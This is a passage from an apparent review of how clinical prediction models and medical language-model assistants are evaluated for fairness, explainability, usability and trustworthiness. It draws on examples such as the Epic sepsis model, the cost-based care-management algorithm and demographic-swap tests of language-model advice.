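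Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017 in a study of software that predicts reoffending. If two groups have different incidences, a model can equalise any two of the measures, but the third must then differ. With the incidences at Tufts, the choices look like this:

| Equal in both groups | What must differ | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV 15%, sensitivity 60% | False-positive rate | 13.8% | 6.6% |
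| Sensitivity 60%, false-positive rate 10% | PPV | 20% | 10% |
| PPV 15%, false-positive rate 10% | Sensitivity | 43% | 91% |

The conflict disappears if the groups have the same incidence or if the model produces no false positives. It also disappears if the model flags nobody, but such a model would be useless.

Calibration leads to a similar conflict, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in 2016. If a model is calibrated, its average predicted risk in a group equals the incidence p. Let a be the average prediction for patients with the condition and b the average for those without it. Then:

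p = p × a + (1 − p) × b, and therefore p/(1 − p) = b/(1 − a)

Suppose a calibrated model gives ill patients the same average risk in two groups, and does the same for well patients. The disease must then be equally common in both groups, unless the predictions are perfect (a risk of 1 for every ill patient and 0 for every well patient). If the disease is more common in one group, a calibrated but imperfect model therefore has to give higher average risks to that group's ill patients, its well patients or both.

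The gap in false-positive rates at Tufts does not prove that the model is unfair to White patients. Sepsis was twice as common among them, so with similar PPV and sensitivity their false-positive rate had to be about twice as high. Age may explain part of the gap, because false alerts were far more common in patients over 69 and Tuttle and colleagues did not compare patients of different races at the same age.

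Wong and colleagues checked the same model for fairness at four other health systems. They found that its performance followed each group's sepsis rate, with no major deviations by age, sex, race or ethnicity. However, they compared AUROCs and typical scores, not sensitivity at the alert threshold, so the model could still have missed a larger share of sepsis cases in some groups than in others. They also looked at one characteristic at a time, which could hide a problem affecting only older Black women, for example.

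### Choosing among 63 measures

*Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) found 63 fairness measures in 42 studies. Researchers designed only 19 of them for health care, and only one measures clinical utility. Many of the others come from computer science, where the usual examples are credit scores and reoffending.

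Matos and colleagues advise evaluators to decide first whether the labels are a fair record of who was ill. If they are, evaluators can compare the model's performance between groups, as 48 of the 63 measures do. If the labels reflect unequal access to care, a model can reproduce that inequality and still score equally well for every group. Comparing how often the model flags patients in each group does not rely on the labels, so it may reveal a problem that the performance measures miss.

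Their verdicts on the main measures are:

| Verdict | Measure | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | AUROC in each group | Only alongside a comparison of calibration |
| Recommended | Flagging rates among patients with the same legitimate risk factors | The factors must not work differently in different groups |
| Recommended | Net benefit in each group | There must be a clear clinical decision to evaluate |
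| Use with caution | Sensitivity and false-positive rate | Report both, and justify the threshold |
| Use with caution | PPV and its counterpart for unflagged patients | Report both, and justify the threshold |
| Use with caution | Single-number summaries of calibration | Show a calibration plot for each group as well |
| Inadvisable | Equalised odds, which merges sensitivity and false-positive rate | It is unclear how to combine the two |
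| Inadvisable | Gaps in accuracy or F1 | A worse model can score better |

AUROC depends partly on how ill the patients without the condition are, so the recommendation to use it calls for caution. At Tufts, AUROC was 0.89 for Black patients and 0.84 for White patients, but the difference may only mean that the Black patients without sepsis were younger or less ill than their White counterparts.

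Net benefit is more informative, although Matos and colleagues want more testing of it as a fairness measure. If the Tufts hospitals would accept up to 19 false alerts for each true one, the Epic model's net benefit is 16.7 per 1,000 hospitalisations for White patients and 8.4 for Black patients. This gap mostly reflects a difference in incidence. A perfect model's net benefit would equal the incidence, which is 38.7 per 1,000 for White patients and 19.2 for Black patients, so the Epic model delivers a little over 43% of the possible benefit in both groups. It is also better than having no alerts in both groups.

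Matos and colleagues prefer setting a minimum standard for every group to requiring equal results. A model can perform equally badly for every group, and the same gap can matter more or less depending on the level of performance. An AUROC of 0.90 in one group and 0.80 in another may be acceptable, whereas 0.70 and 0.60 may mean the model is not good enough for the second group. Requiring equal results also gives developers a reason to make a model worse for the group it serves best.

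Matos and colleagues acknowledge that, under a minimum standard, a group that benefits less from the start may be the first to lose out as the model ages. They cite a study of surgical patients at US veterans' hospitals in which a model for predicting pneumonia became less accurate over ten years, with a larger decline for Black patients. They do not specify the minimum. One workable rule would require the model to be reasonably calibrated in every group and have a higher net benefit than both treating everyone and treating no one. A hospital could then investigate any remaining gap without having to remove it whatever the consequences.

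### How unfairness enters a model

The best-known case of a biased label is a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), obtained the program's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of an academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients who scored at or above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

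The program scored patients' need by predicting the cost of their future care. Black patients received less care than equally ill White patients, so their care cost less. In the whole sample, Black patients had more chronic conditions (1.9 against 1.2) but made fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year against 4.9). A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

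Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. The program was therefore well calibrated for cost, the label it predicted, and an ordinary validation study would not have revealed the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by comparing the scores with patients' health.

NIHCM's *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?* describes how researchers estimated the number of patients affected by the bias. They replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

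The sepsis label could have a similar fault. Because the Sepsis-3 definition depends on what staff order, the figures leave out sepsis that nobody suspected. Suppose staff at Tufts overlooked sepsis in another 40 Black patients, and the model flagged only 10 of them. Its sensitivity for Black patients would then be 48% (56 of 117) instead of 60%. There is no evidence that this happened, but a comparison based on the same label could not detect it. A hospital can look for such cases by having clinicians review the charts of patients from each group who became seriously ill without a sepsis diagnosis.

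Inputs can also reflect access to care. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model whose predictors included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. None of these is relevant to strokes, but all are more common in the records of people who see a doctor often. Such a model may underestimate the risk of people who rarely see one.

Some instruments measure less accurately in certain groups. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in the blood by shining light through a finger, and dark skin can make its reading too high. In 2020, Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In 11.7% of the paired measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients, the oximeter showed 92% to 96% while the blood sample showed dangerously low oxygen (below 88%). A model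 that uses oximeter readings will therefore tend to underestimate how ill some Black patients are. If the hospital also uses those readings to decide who had organ failure, the label will contain the same error, and the model will look accurate.

Having too little data from a group causes a different problem. One set of chest X-rays from Stanford, for example, has about ten images of White patients for each image of a Black patient. Training minimises the average error over all patients, so a model can fail to learn a pattern that is important only in a small group without raising that average much. The model may therefore work worst for small groups, and its performance in them is also harder to measure precisely because there are fewer patients to test it on.

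Image models can infer a patient's demographic group without being given it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained networks to find disease in chest X-rays and found that the networks' internal features revealed the patient's age, sex and race to a high degree. The more a network's features revealed, the more its error rates tended to differ between groups, with a correlation of 0.82 for age when the task was to recognise a normal X-ray. This suggests that networks use demographic characteristics as shortcuts, but the correlation does not prove it, because a network can contain information that it does not use for its predictions.

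### Whether to use race as an input

Advocates of removing race as an input point out that it is a social category and a poor substitute for biology. Lung function tests are the standard example. Race-adjusted formulas assumed that Black people normally have smaller lungs, so a result that counted as reduced in a White patient could count as normal in a Black patient. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that doctors underdiagnosed lung disease in Black patients, and that an American Thoracic Society panel decided in 2023 against considering race and ethnicity when interpreting the tests.

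The argument for keeping race in a model is that removing it can make predictions worse for the people its removal is meant to protect. Matos and colleagues describe a study that used data on 477,558 people in Britain to predict type 2 diabetes, so that doctors could refer those at high risk to a prevention programme. Including ethnicity increased the net benefit for Asian and Black people. Each group made up only about 2% of the data, so a model without ethnicity mostly reflected the risks of everyone else.

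Studies conflict on whether leaving out sensitive characteristics makes a model fairer. In *FAIM*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) predicted which emergency patients would be admitted to hospital in Boston and Singapore. Leaving out race and sex cut the largest gap in sensitivity between groups from 32 to 16 percentage points in Boston and from 30 to 25 in Singapore, and accuracy hardly changed. But in a study of glaucoma patients that Matos and colleagues cite, leaving out sensitive characteristics increased the difference in flagging rates between men and women from 0.038 to 0.134.

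Part of the disagreement probably comes from the labels. Diabetes is a disease, and ethnicity can add information about its risk that the other inputs miss, whereas admission is a decision by staff, so a model given a patient's race can learn to repeat any unequal treatment in past decisions. A developer who wants to include race should therefore be able to explain what it stands for, and should test whether a direct measurement, such as income or kidney function, would work as well. The glaucoma result does not fit this explanation neatly, because surgery is also a decision by doctors. That result also concerns flagging rates, which need not be equal if one group needs more surgery.

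Removing race from a model's inputs is not enough to make the model fair. The program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race, and its bias came from using cost as the label. Removing race from the inputs of an image model has little effect because the network can infer race from the image.

### Testing the remedies

Changing the label worked well for the care program. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with its manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. They then tried a label that combined costs with the number of active chronic conditions. The excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same score fell by 84% according to NIHCM, or 86% according to Chicago Booth. The new label is still imperfect because people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions. Both figures describe the scores and do not measure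 whether patients became healthier.

Better data help only if they address the cause of the unfairness. If a model does badly in a group because its training data include few such patients, more records from that group should help. If the label is wrong, training on more records will reproduce the error. Cost data from another million patients would not have fixed the care program, and recruiting more Black patients would not correct a faulty oximeter.

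Reweighting makes some records count more than others during training, without changing the records themselves. In the common version, each patient's weight depends on their group and whether they have the condition. The weight is the number of such patients there would be if the condition were equally common in every group, divided by the actual number. In the Tufts data, sepsis occurred in 3.3% of all hospitalisations, so at that rate there would have been 132 Black patients with sepsis. There were 77, so each would get a weight of 132/77, or 1.7. Each White patient with sepsis would get a weight of about 0.85.

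Reweighting is reasonable if the recorded difference in incidence is an error. But if Black patients at Tufts really have less sepsis, the model learns a false incidence from the reweighted data, so it overestimates their risk and underestimates the risk for White patients.

Liu and colleagues compared several remedies in the same patients. The gap in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest sensitivity among combinations of race and sex. The other columns give the average of sensitivity and specificity over all patients, calculated from the study's results.

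| Remedy | Gap, Boston | Average, Boston | Gap, Singapore | Average, Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 points | 72% | 30 points | 73% |
| Leave out race and sex | 16 | 72% | 25 | 73% |
| Reweighting | 21 | 72% | 24 | 73% |
| FAIM | 13 | 72% | 23 | 73% |
| Fairness constraint during training | 4 | 71% | 4 | 66% |
| Adjusting outputs afterwards | 73 | 59% | 69 | 60% |

FAIM generates hundreds of models that are almost as accurate as the best one, ranks them by fairness and lets clinicians choose. It did slightly better than reweighting or than leaving out race and sex, with almost no loss of accuracy. But a gap of 23 points in Singapore is still large, and all of these results come from the method's developers.

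The fairness constraint, which penalises a model during training for treating groups differently, almost eliminated the gap. Liu and colleagues stress the accompanying fall in AUROC, from 0.79 to 0.71 in Boston. That comparison puts the constrained model at a disadvantage, because it gave only yes-or-no answers and so could not rank patients as finely. At a single threshold, performance fell by about one percentage point in Boston and about seven in Singapore, where sensitivity dropped from 71% to 54%.

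Adjusting outputs afterwards is the closest of these remedies to using a separate threshold for each group. The method changes some patients' results, partly at random, to make the groups' error rates match, but in this test it more than doubled the gap. Since that is the opposite of the intended effect, the method probably failed on this particular dataset. The result is therefore weak evidence about group-specific thresholds in general, but it is still a reason to test such a correction before installing it. The randomness is also hard to defend in patient care, because two identical patients can get different results.

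Group-specific thresholds can equalise sensitivity or false-positive rates, but they are less fair between individuals. If a model is well calibrated, a Black patient and a White patient who both have a 10% risk stand to gain equally from treatment, yet separate thresholds could mean treating only one of them. If the model is badly calibrated in one group, separate thresholds can compensate, but so can recalibrating the model for that group, which also gives doctors correct risks.

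### Levelling down

Levelling down means achieving parity by making a model worse for the group it serves better. For example, suppose the Tufts hospitals raised the threshold for White patients only, to match Black patients' 6% false-positive rate. If scores follow bell curves that match the published AUROC, sensitivity for White patients would fall from 63% to roughly 44%. The hospitals would avoid about 1,800 false alerts but miss about 150 more cases of sepsis, or one for every 12 false alerts avoided. If a hospital is willing to accept 19 false alerts to catch one case, this change would leave White patients worse off without helping any Black patient.

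The hospitals could instead lower the threshold for Black patients until their false-positive rate reached 15%. By the same rough method, the model would catch about 12 more of their 77 sepsis cases and raise about 370 more false alerts. That is about 30 false alerts for each extra case caught, so by the same standard this change would make Black patients worse off.

Levelling down is easiest to condemn when one group's loss brings the other no gain. If patients compete for something scarce, though, one group's loss can help the other. The care program had limited places, so a place taken from a healthier White patient could go to a sicker Black one. Sepsis alerts have no such limit, although the nurses who respond to them have limited time.

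Yang and colleagues found another drawback of parity in chest X-rays. Among models that recognise normal X-rays, those with more equal error rates between age groups tended to have less equal calibration (correlation −0.85). This conflict is expected from the arithmetic, and an evaluator who looks only at error rates will see an improvement while the predicted risks become less reliable for one of the groups.

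### Whether a correction survives a move

A method that reduces unfairness at one hospital may fail at another. Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on X-rays from Boston using several such methods, and tested them on five collections from elsewhere, including Spain and Vietnam. The methods worked on the Boston X-rays. For example, ordinary models had a 20-point gap in missed diagnoses of an enlarged heart between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over, and the best methods closed it with little loss of AUROC.

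Models that ranked patients well in Boston also tended to do so elsewhere, but fairness did not carry over as reliably. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic characteristic examined, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was weak. The correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was 0.98 for age groups in diagnosing fluid around the lungs, but −0.50 for sex and race combined in diagnosing collapsed lungs.

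A model that is fair in one hospital can become unfair in another if its performance worsens more for one group than for others. Yang and colleagues trained a model at Stanford to recognise normal X-rays, and it wrongly cleared ill women and ill men at the same rate there. On X-rays from Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. Correcting the model at Stanford could not have prevented this, because there was no gap there to correct.

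Models whose internal features revealed the least about patients' demographics had, on average, smaller fairness gaps at other hospitals than models chosen for having the smallest gap where they were developed. This helps a developer who has no data from the buyer's hospital, but it is a tendency across many models and does not guarantee that a particular one will be fair. Only two of the six collections recorded race, so there is less evidence on race than on age and sex.

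The later study of veterans' hospitals suggests that fairness can also decline over time at the same hospitals. Each round of local testing therefore has to include the comparison between groups, even if the vendor has already corrected the model.

### Changing only the patient's demographics

Evaluators can test fairness more directly in language-model assistants. They write a case, change only the description of the patient, for example from a White man to a Black woman, and compare the advice. The moral claim is that patients who differ only in a characteristic irrelevant to their care should get the same advice. Comparing groups of real patients cannot directly test whether a system meets this standard, because the groups usually differ in health as well.

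In the largest such test, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 demographic versions and collected more than 1.7 million outputs, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. All nine models showed these patterns, and neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines justified the differences.

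Newer models are not necessarily fairer. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. For several LGBTQIA+ descriptions, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case, while GPT-4o had recommended it in 41% to 73% of cases for similar groups. GPT-5 also rated cases from several marginalised groups as more urgent but recommended less advanced testing for them. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5, and each new model needs to be tested separately.

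The pattern appears in Chinese models as well as American ones. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) tested Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan and found differences by sex, ethnicity, income and insurance. Qwen, for example, estimated that women needed less pain medication. The models also differed from one another on the same task, so a result for one model is weak evidence about another.

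*From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) examined sex and race in combination in emergency triage. It found that language models handled missing data and changes of setting better than conventional machine learning did, but, as the title indicates, they were still biased.

One likely cause of unfairness is the text the models learned from. *Same child, different risk* cites a study in which four commercial models repeated debunked claims about biological differences between races. Changing the prompt can help in some cases. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, found this approach promising, though few of the studies it covered tested any remedy.

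Some differences in advice are fair. A patient's sex changes the likely causes of abdominal pain, and a homeless patient may need a different discharge plan. More urgent care can be a benefit or a burden, depending on whether the patient needs it. Recommending mental health screening for every patient with a certain label is much harder to defend, since the clinical facts were the same.

Chance can produce differences too. With 32 descriptions and four questions, each model has 128 comparisons, about six of which would look significant at the usual 5% level even if the model treated everyone alike. The *Nature Medicine* results remained significant after a correction for this. Evaluators also need to run each version several times and compare the differences between descriptions with the differences between identical runs.

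These tests may underestimate bias in practice. Kusner and Loftus, in a 2020 commentary reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, point out that few aspects of discrimination are as easy to test as changing a name. A real chart also reveals a patient's background through her address, her insurance and the way earlier doctors wrote about her. But the tests could also exaggerate the effect of a demographic label, because the label is more prominent in a short invented case than in a long record.

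A hospital can reduce both problems by using its own anonymised notes. Staff can take 50 cases, change the description of the patient and any details that obviously follow from it, and run each version through the model several times. A clinician who doesn't know what the evaluators expect can then judge whether any difference in the advice has a medical reason. Fifty cases are too few to detect small differences, but enough to reveal a model that sends every gay patient for a mental health assessment.

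## Where the four criteria support or conflict with one another

Improving a system on one criterion can make it better or worse on another. For example, correcting an unfair model changes how it uses its inputs, so the explanations that doctors have learned to expect may no longer apply.

### Explainability and fairness

Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, measured this effect with models that estimate a feverish young child's risk of a urinary tract infection. They trained four types of model on seven inputs, such as age, fever and previous infections, then retrained each under a constraint that pushed sensitivity and false-positive rates to be equal for Black and non-Black children.

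Before and after the correction, they ranked the inputs by Shapley value and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation. With seven inputs, and d as the number of places an input moves, it is:

ρ = 1 − (sum of d²)/56

A ρ of 1 means that the order of the inputs did not change. For logistic regression, the simplest model, ρ was 0.96 over all children, the same as if two neighbouring inputs had swapped places. For a neural network, it was 0.75 among non-Black children and 0.57 among Black children. The order for Black children changed more than it would have if the top input had dropped to fifth place and the next four had each moved up one, which would have given a ρ of 0.64.

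The study also labels some rankings as significantly different only because it could not show that they were correlated. With seven inputs, failing to show a correlation is weak evidence of a difference, and one of the rankings labelled this way had a correlation of 0.93.

A faithful explanation should change if the model stops relying on something that put one group at a disadvantage. But a hospital that corrects a model for fairness needs to test the explanations again, tell staff what has changed, and check that the model still works. The neural network's sensitivity fell from 53% to 1%. A model that flags almost nobody has nearly equal error rates in every group, and Shapley values would still rank its inputs, so checks of fairness and explainability could both miss the failure.

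Readability can also help people make a model fairer. Liu and colleagues compared their fairer models with the originals and found that the triage score remained important, while the Boston model relied less on patients' pain scores. Clinicians can judge whether a change like that makes medical sense.

Explanations may be less faithful for some groups than for others. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured how well simple models, built to explain another model by imitating it, reproduced its predictions for each group. In records of 21,139 intensive care patients, this fidelity differed between women and men by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points of AUROC for LIME, a method that fits a simple model around one patient at a time. The gap reached 8.1 points for a short decision tree that imitated the model across all patients, even though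 the model being explained flagged women and men at nearly the same rate. Across the study's four datasets, the minority group did not always have the least faithful explanations.

Explanations written by language models can also be less faithful for some social groups than for others. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), whose examples come from outside medicine, found 19 such gaps, all in smaller models. These models tended to replace true details with more plausible ones. The two most expensive models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, had no gaps.

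Explainability and fairness need to be measured separately. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026), an intervention changed the explanation measures but not the fairness measures. An auditor who checked only the explanations could not have told whether the model had become fairer.

### Explainability and trust

Good explanations can lower trust. For *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) recruited 818 people online, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Participants saw a model's loan decisions, each with a chart explaining it. The model approved loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women. One of the seven cases compared a man and a woman who were identical in every other recorded respect, and the model approved only one of them.

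Among the 438 people who saw one of six standard charts, those who understood the model better trusted it less (correlation −0.28). Perceived bias explained the link, as people with a better understanding noticed more bias, and people who noticed bias trusted the model less. Once the analysis accounted for perceived bias, understanding had no significant effect on trust.

People who understood the model had good reason to trust it less, because it did treat women worse. Trust rose by 0.44 standard deviations when the researchers substituted a fairer model, but it also rose by 0.20 when they kept the biased model and redesigned the chart so that people noticed less bias. A vendor could therefore raise users' trust by hiding a fault, and a satisfaction survey would record this as an improvement.

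Clinicians may not respond in the same way. The loan model had only five inputs, and participants may have expected bias as soon as they saw that one was sex. A clinical model can have hundreds of inputs, and its bias may come from a label that no chart displays, as it did in the program that used cost to represent need. Participants in the loan study also trusted the model more when they thought it would lend to them, whereas a doctor deciding about someone else has no such personal interest. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated gestational age with a model's help, and adding explanations did not significantly change their reliance on the model or their reported trust in it. The two results are compatible, since an explanation should lower trust only if it reveals a fault.

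### Usability and the other three criteria

Lowering an alert threshold catches more cases but gives staff more work. At the invented hospital, lowering the threshold raised sensitivity from 60% to 75% and daily alerts from 8 to 15. If the extra work led nurses to ignore one in five of all alerts at random, they would act on 0.75 × 0.8, or 60%, of sepsis cases, the same share as when they answered every alert at the higher threshold.

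Information about uncertainty can help clinicians decide when to overrule a system, but it can also mislead or overload them. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* describes a study in which clinicians diagnosed better when they could see how certain the system was. They did worse when the system was highly certain, possibly because they stopped checking. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), 16 healthcare professionals were significantly less confident in their decisions with an uncertainty display than without one. Lower confidence is an improvement if they had been too confident before, but it does harm if it makes them hesitate over sound plans. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) warns that clinicians may ignore uncertainty information that is too complex and treat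 the output as simply right or wrong.

Explanations can make a system easier to use without improving decisions. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested an interpretable assistant with 16 clinicians. Their mental workload fell and their confidence rose, but their diagnostic accuracy did not improve significantly. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, an experiment with 22 clinicians, decision trees took the least mental effort and flowcharts the most, while highlighted text earned the most trust. The format had no significant effect on accuracy. Studies this small could miss a moderate benefit, but if confidence rises and accuracy does not, clinicians may also become more confident in their mistakes.

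Usability can conflict with fairness when a system gives a set of possible diagnoses, as in conformal prediction. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) cites research in which people made more accurate decisions with smaller sets. Sets tend to be larger for groups in which the model is less accurate, so people get less help with decisions about those groups. If the sets contain the right diagnosis less often for one group, correcting this means adding diagnoses to that group's sets, which makes them more reliable but less useful.

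### Trustworthiness and fairness

Training a model on more local data usually improves its average performance but can make it less accurate for a small group of patients. If accuracy rises by 2 points for 90% of patients and falls by 10 points for the rest, the average still rises by 0.8 points.

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested how adding training data affects accuracy for different patient groups, using intensive care records from 12 US hospitals. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, then added 1,000 more from the same hospital or another. At one hospital, extra data from any source raised accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but almost always lowered it for patients in the "Other" category. At a second hospital, accuracy rose overall and for White patients, but sometimes fell sharply for Black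 patients and those in the "Other" category, even when the extra patients came from the same hospital. Each test used only 400 patients, so some of the changes in small groups may be chance. Choosing data with more patients from the disadvantaged group did not reliably help.

Retraining the federal Medicare agency's readmission model, by contrast, narrowed the differences between groups. Retraining an opioid model in *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* improved its overall performance, but disparities remained for high-risk patients, such as those who had already taken opioids.

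The effect on fairness can even differ between diagnoses within one model. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of adapting a general X-ray model to specific findings. The best method raised the AUROC for all eight findings, from 0.791 to 0.855 for pneumonia, but it widened the differences between racial groups for pneumonia while narrowing them for lung lesions. The researchers also applied this method to different layers of the network. The version that used only early layers revealed the least about race but had the largest gaps between groups, contrary to the tendency that Yang and colleagues reported. Measuring how much a network reveals about race is therefore a poor substitute for measuring its performance in each group.

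Making a model fairer need not reduce its overall performance. In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, correcting models for combinations of race, ethnicity and sex reduced calibration error within these groups by 22.3% and missed cases by 11.3% in one set of patients. The AUROC did not change.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

Many researchers assume that a readable model must be less accurate. *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score*, for instance, describes explainable boosting machines as models that "sacrifice accuracy for explainability". These models learn a separate curve for each input, such as one showing how risk changes with age, and a doctor can inspect every curve. The model then adds up the values from the curves, sometimes with terms for pairs of inputs.

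For tables of patient data, the evidence mostly contradicts the assumption:

| Data | Readable model | AUROC | Complex models | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary infection in children | Logistic regression | 0.78 | Random forest, XGBoost, neural network | 0.77–0.78 |
| Perinatal mental health | Explainable boosting machine | 0.821 | Random forest | 0.795 |
| Heart disease, from health surveys | Explainable boosting machine | 0.843 | Four complex models | 0.843–0.844 |

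The first row comes from Anderson and Visweswaran, the second from *Investigating Protective and Risk Factors and Predictive Insights*, and the third from *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026). The survey data are simpler than hospital records, but *Real-world risk stratification for coronary heart disease*, which used records shared between health organisations, also found a readable regression comparable to the complex method XGBoost. The researchers still chose XGBoost, partly because Shapley values could explain it, although the regression would have needed no added explanation.

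Making a model very compact may slightly reduce its accuracy. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), which used 40 datasets, the explainable boosting machine had the highest average AUROC (0.919, against 0.917 for two complex methods). Two readable models that were more compact scored 0.6 to 1.4 points below the leaders. But an explainable boosting machine with 200 curves is much harder to understand than a score with three rules, so the most accurate readable model may not be one a doctor can check at the bedside.

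The evidence for images is weaker. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026) surveys models that compare parts of a scan with learned examples, and reports that several match the accuracy of ordinary networks on their own benchmarks. However, such models are harder to design and train, and the survey found no explanations of this kind in 27 studies of models that outline organs or tumours.

Some image models are also less readable than they look. Concept bottleneck models first score named features, such as an irregular border, and then base the diagnosis on those scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Information Pursuit for Interpretable and Reliable Medical Image Analysis* (2025) explains that the scores can carry other information from the image, a problem called leakage. A doctor may then believe that the border determined the diagnosis when the border score also contained information about the scanner.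 Comparing accuracy alone would not reveal this, so evaluators need to test an image model for faithfulness before counting it as both readable and accurate.

### Adding scores or setting minimums

Cutillo and colleagues treat trustworthiness as one criterion among four. *A Design Framework for operationalizing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Moreno-Sánchez, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for seven principles together, including fairness and transparency. This wider meaning is closer to everyday speech, since few people would call a system trustworthy if it failed one group of patients. But a hospital that scored both trustworthiness in this sense and fairness would count fairness twice, and a low trustworthiness score would not show what needed fixing. The narrower meaning is easier to test, but a high score on it does not amount to approval of the whole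 system.

Even with four separate criteria, adding the scores can hide a failure. Suppose a hospital compares two sepsis systems, and system A gets a low fairness score because it misses most sepsis in patients who speak little English:

| Invented scores out of 10 | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 9 | 7 |
| Explainability | 9 | 7 |
| Usability | 9 | 7 |
| Fairness | 2 | 7 |
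| Total | 29 | 28 |

A has the higher total, but its clear explanations and pleasant screen do not help the patients whose sepsis it misses. Requiring at least 5 on each criterion would rule out A but not B. Changing the weights would still let high scores offset a low one. If fairness counted double, B would beat A by 35 to 31, but a system with 2 for trustworthiness and 9 for everything else would beat both with 38.

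If an evaluator had scored the neural network for urinary infections by adding its accuracy to its equality (1 minus the gap in error rates), the fairness constraint would have raised the score even though the network stopped detecting infections. The constraint lowered accuracy by 0.11 but narrowed the gap by at least 0.13. An evaluator who required a minimum sensitivity would have rejected the network.

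Combining measures within one criterion can also hide problems. *KAISEN* (2026), which tests a fairness audit on synthetic data, reports that a single fairness score would have hidden a conflict between calibration and equal error rates. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) found that models predicting deaths in intensive care could have a high AUROC but poor sensitivity.

To set minimums, a hospital has to decide in advance what it will not give up, which Cresswell also recommends. Moreno-Sánchez and colleagues grade their requirements as "must", "should" or "could", and a "must" works as a minimum. Their grades are open to question, since defining who is responsible for what is a "must" but reporting drift in the data is only a "should", even though drift can make a model's predictions badly wrong. They also want clinicians to set the target for accuracy. The minimum for explainability can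 reasonably vary, since a thoroughly tested image reader may need less explanation than a new treatment recommender.

Minimums have drawbacks too. A system just above the minimum passes and one just below it fails, even if they are almost equally good. If several systems pass, the hospital still has to choose between them, for example by net benefit. There may also be too little evidence to tell whether a system passes. If the minimum sensitivity for every group is 50%, an estimate of 60% from only 30 cases does not show that the system meets it. The hospital should record that result as unproven and keep collecting cases.

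## Studies and reporting standards that can show a system meets the criteria

Developers and hospitals need several kinds of study to show that a system meets all four criteria, because no single study can do so. A test on old records, for example, can show how often a model is right but not whether nurses have time to answer its alerts. These studies mostly get slower and more expensive as they come closer to patient care.

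### What each study design can answer

| Design | Question it answers | Criteria it can support | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Is the model right on past records? | Trustworthiness in one setting, fairness of its errors, faithfulness of its explanations | Usability |
| External validation | Is it still right on patients from another place or period? | Trustworthiness and fairness across settings | Usability, or whether explanations help anyone |
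| Early live evaluation | Can staff use it safely in real work? | Usability | Fairness, because few patients from each group take part |
| Randomised trial | Do decisions or patients' outcomes improve? | Usability, and explainability if only some clinicians see explanations | Trustworthiness in other hospitals or in later versions |
| Follow-up after adoption | Do the results last? | Trustworthiness over time, fairness in small groups, alert burden | Explainability, unless someone tests it separately |

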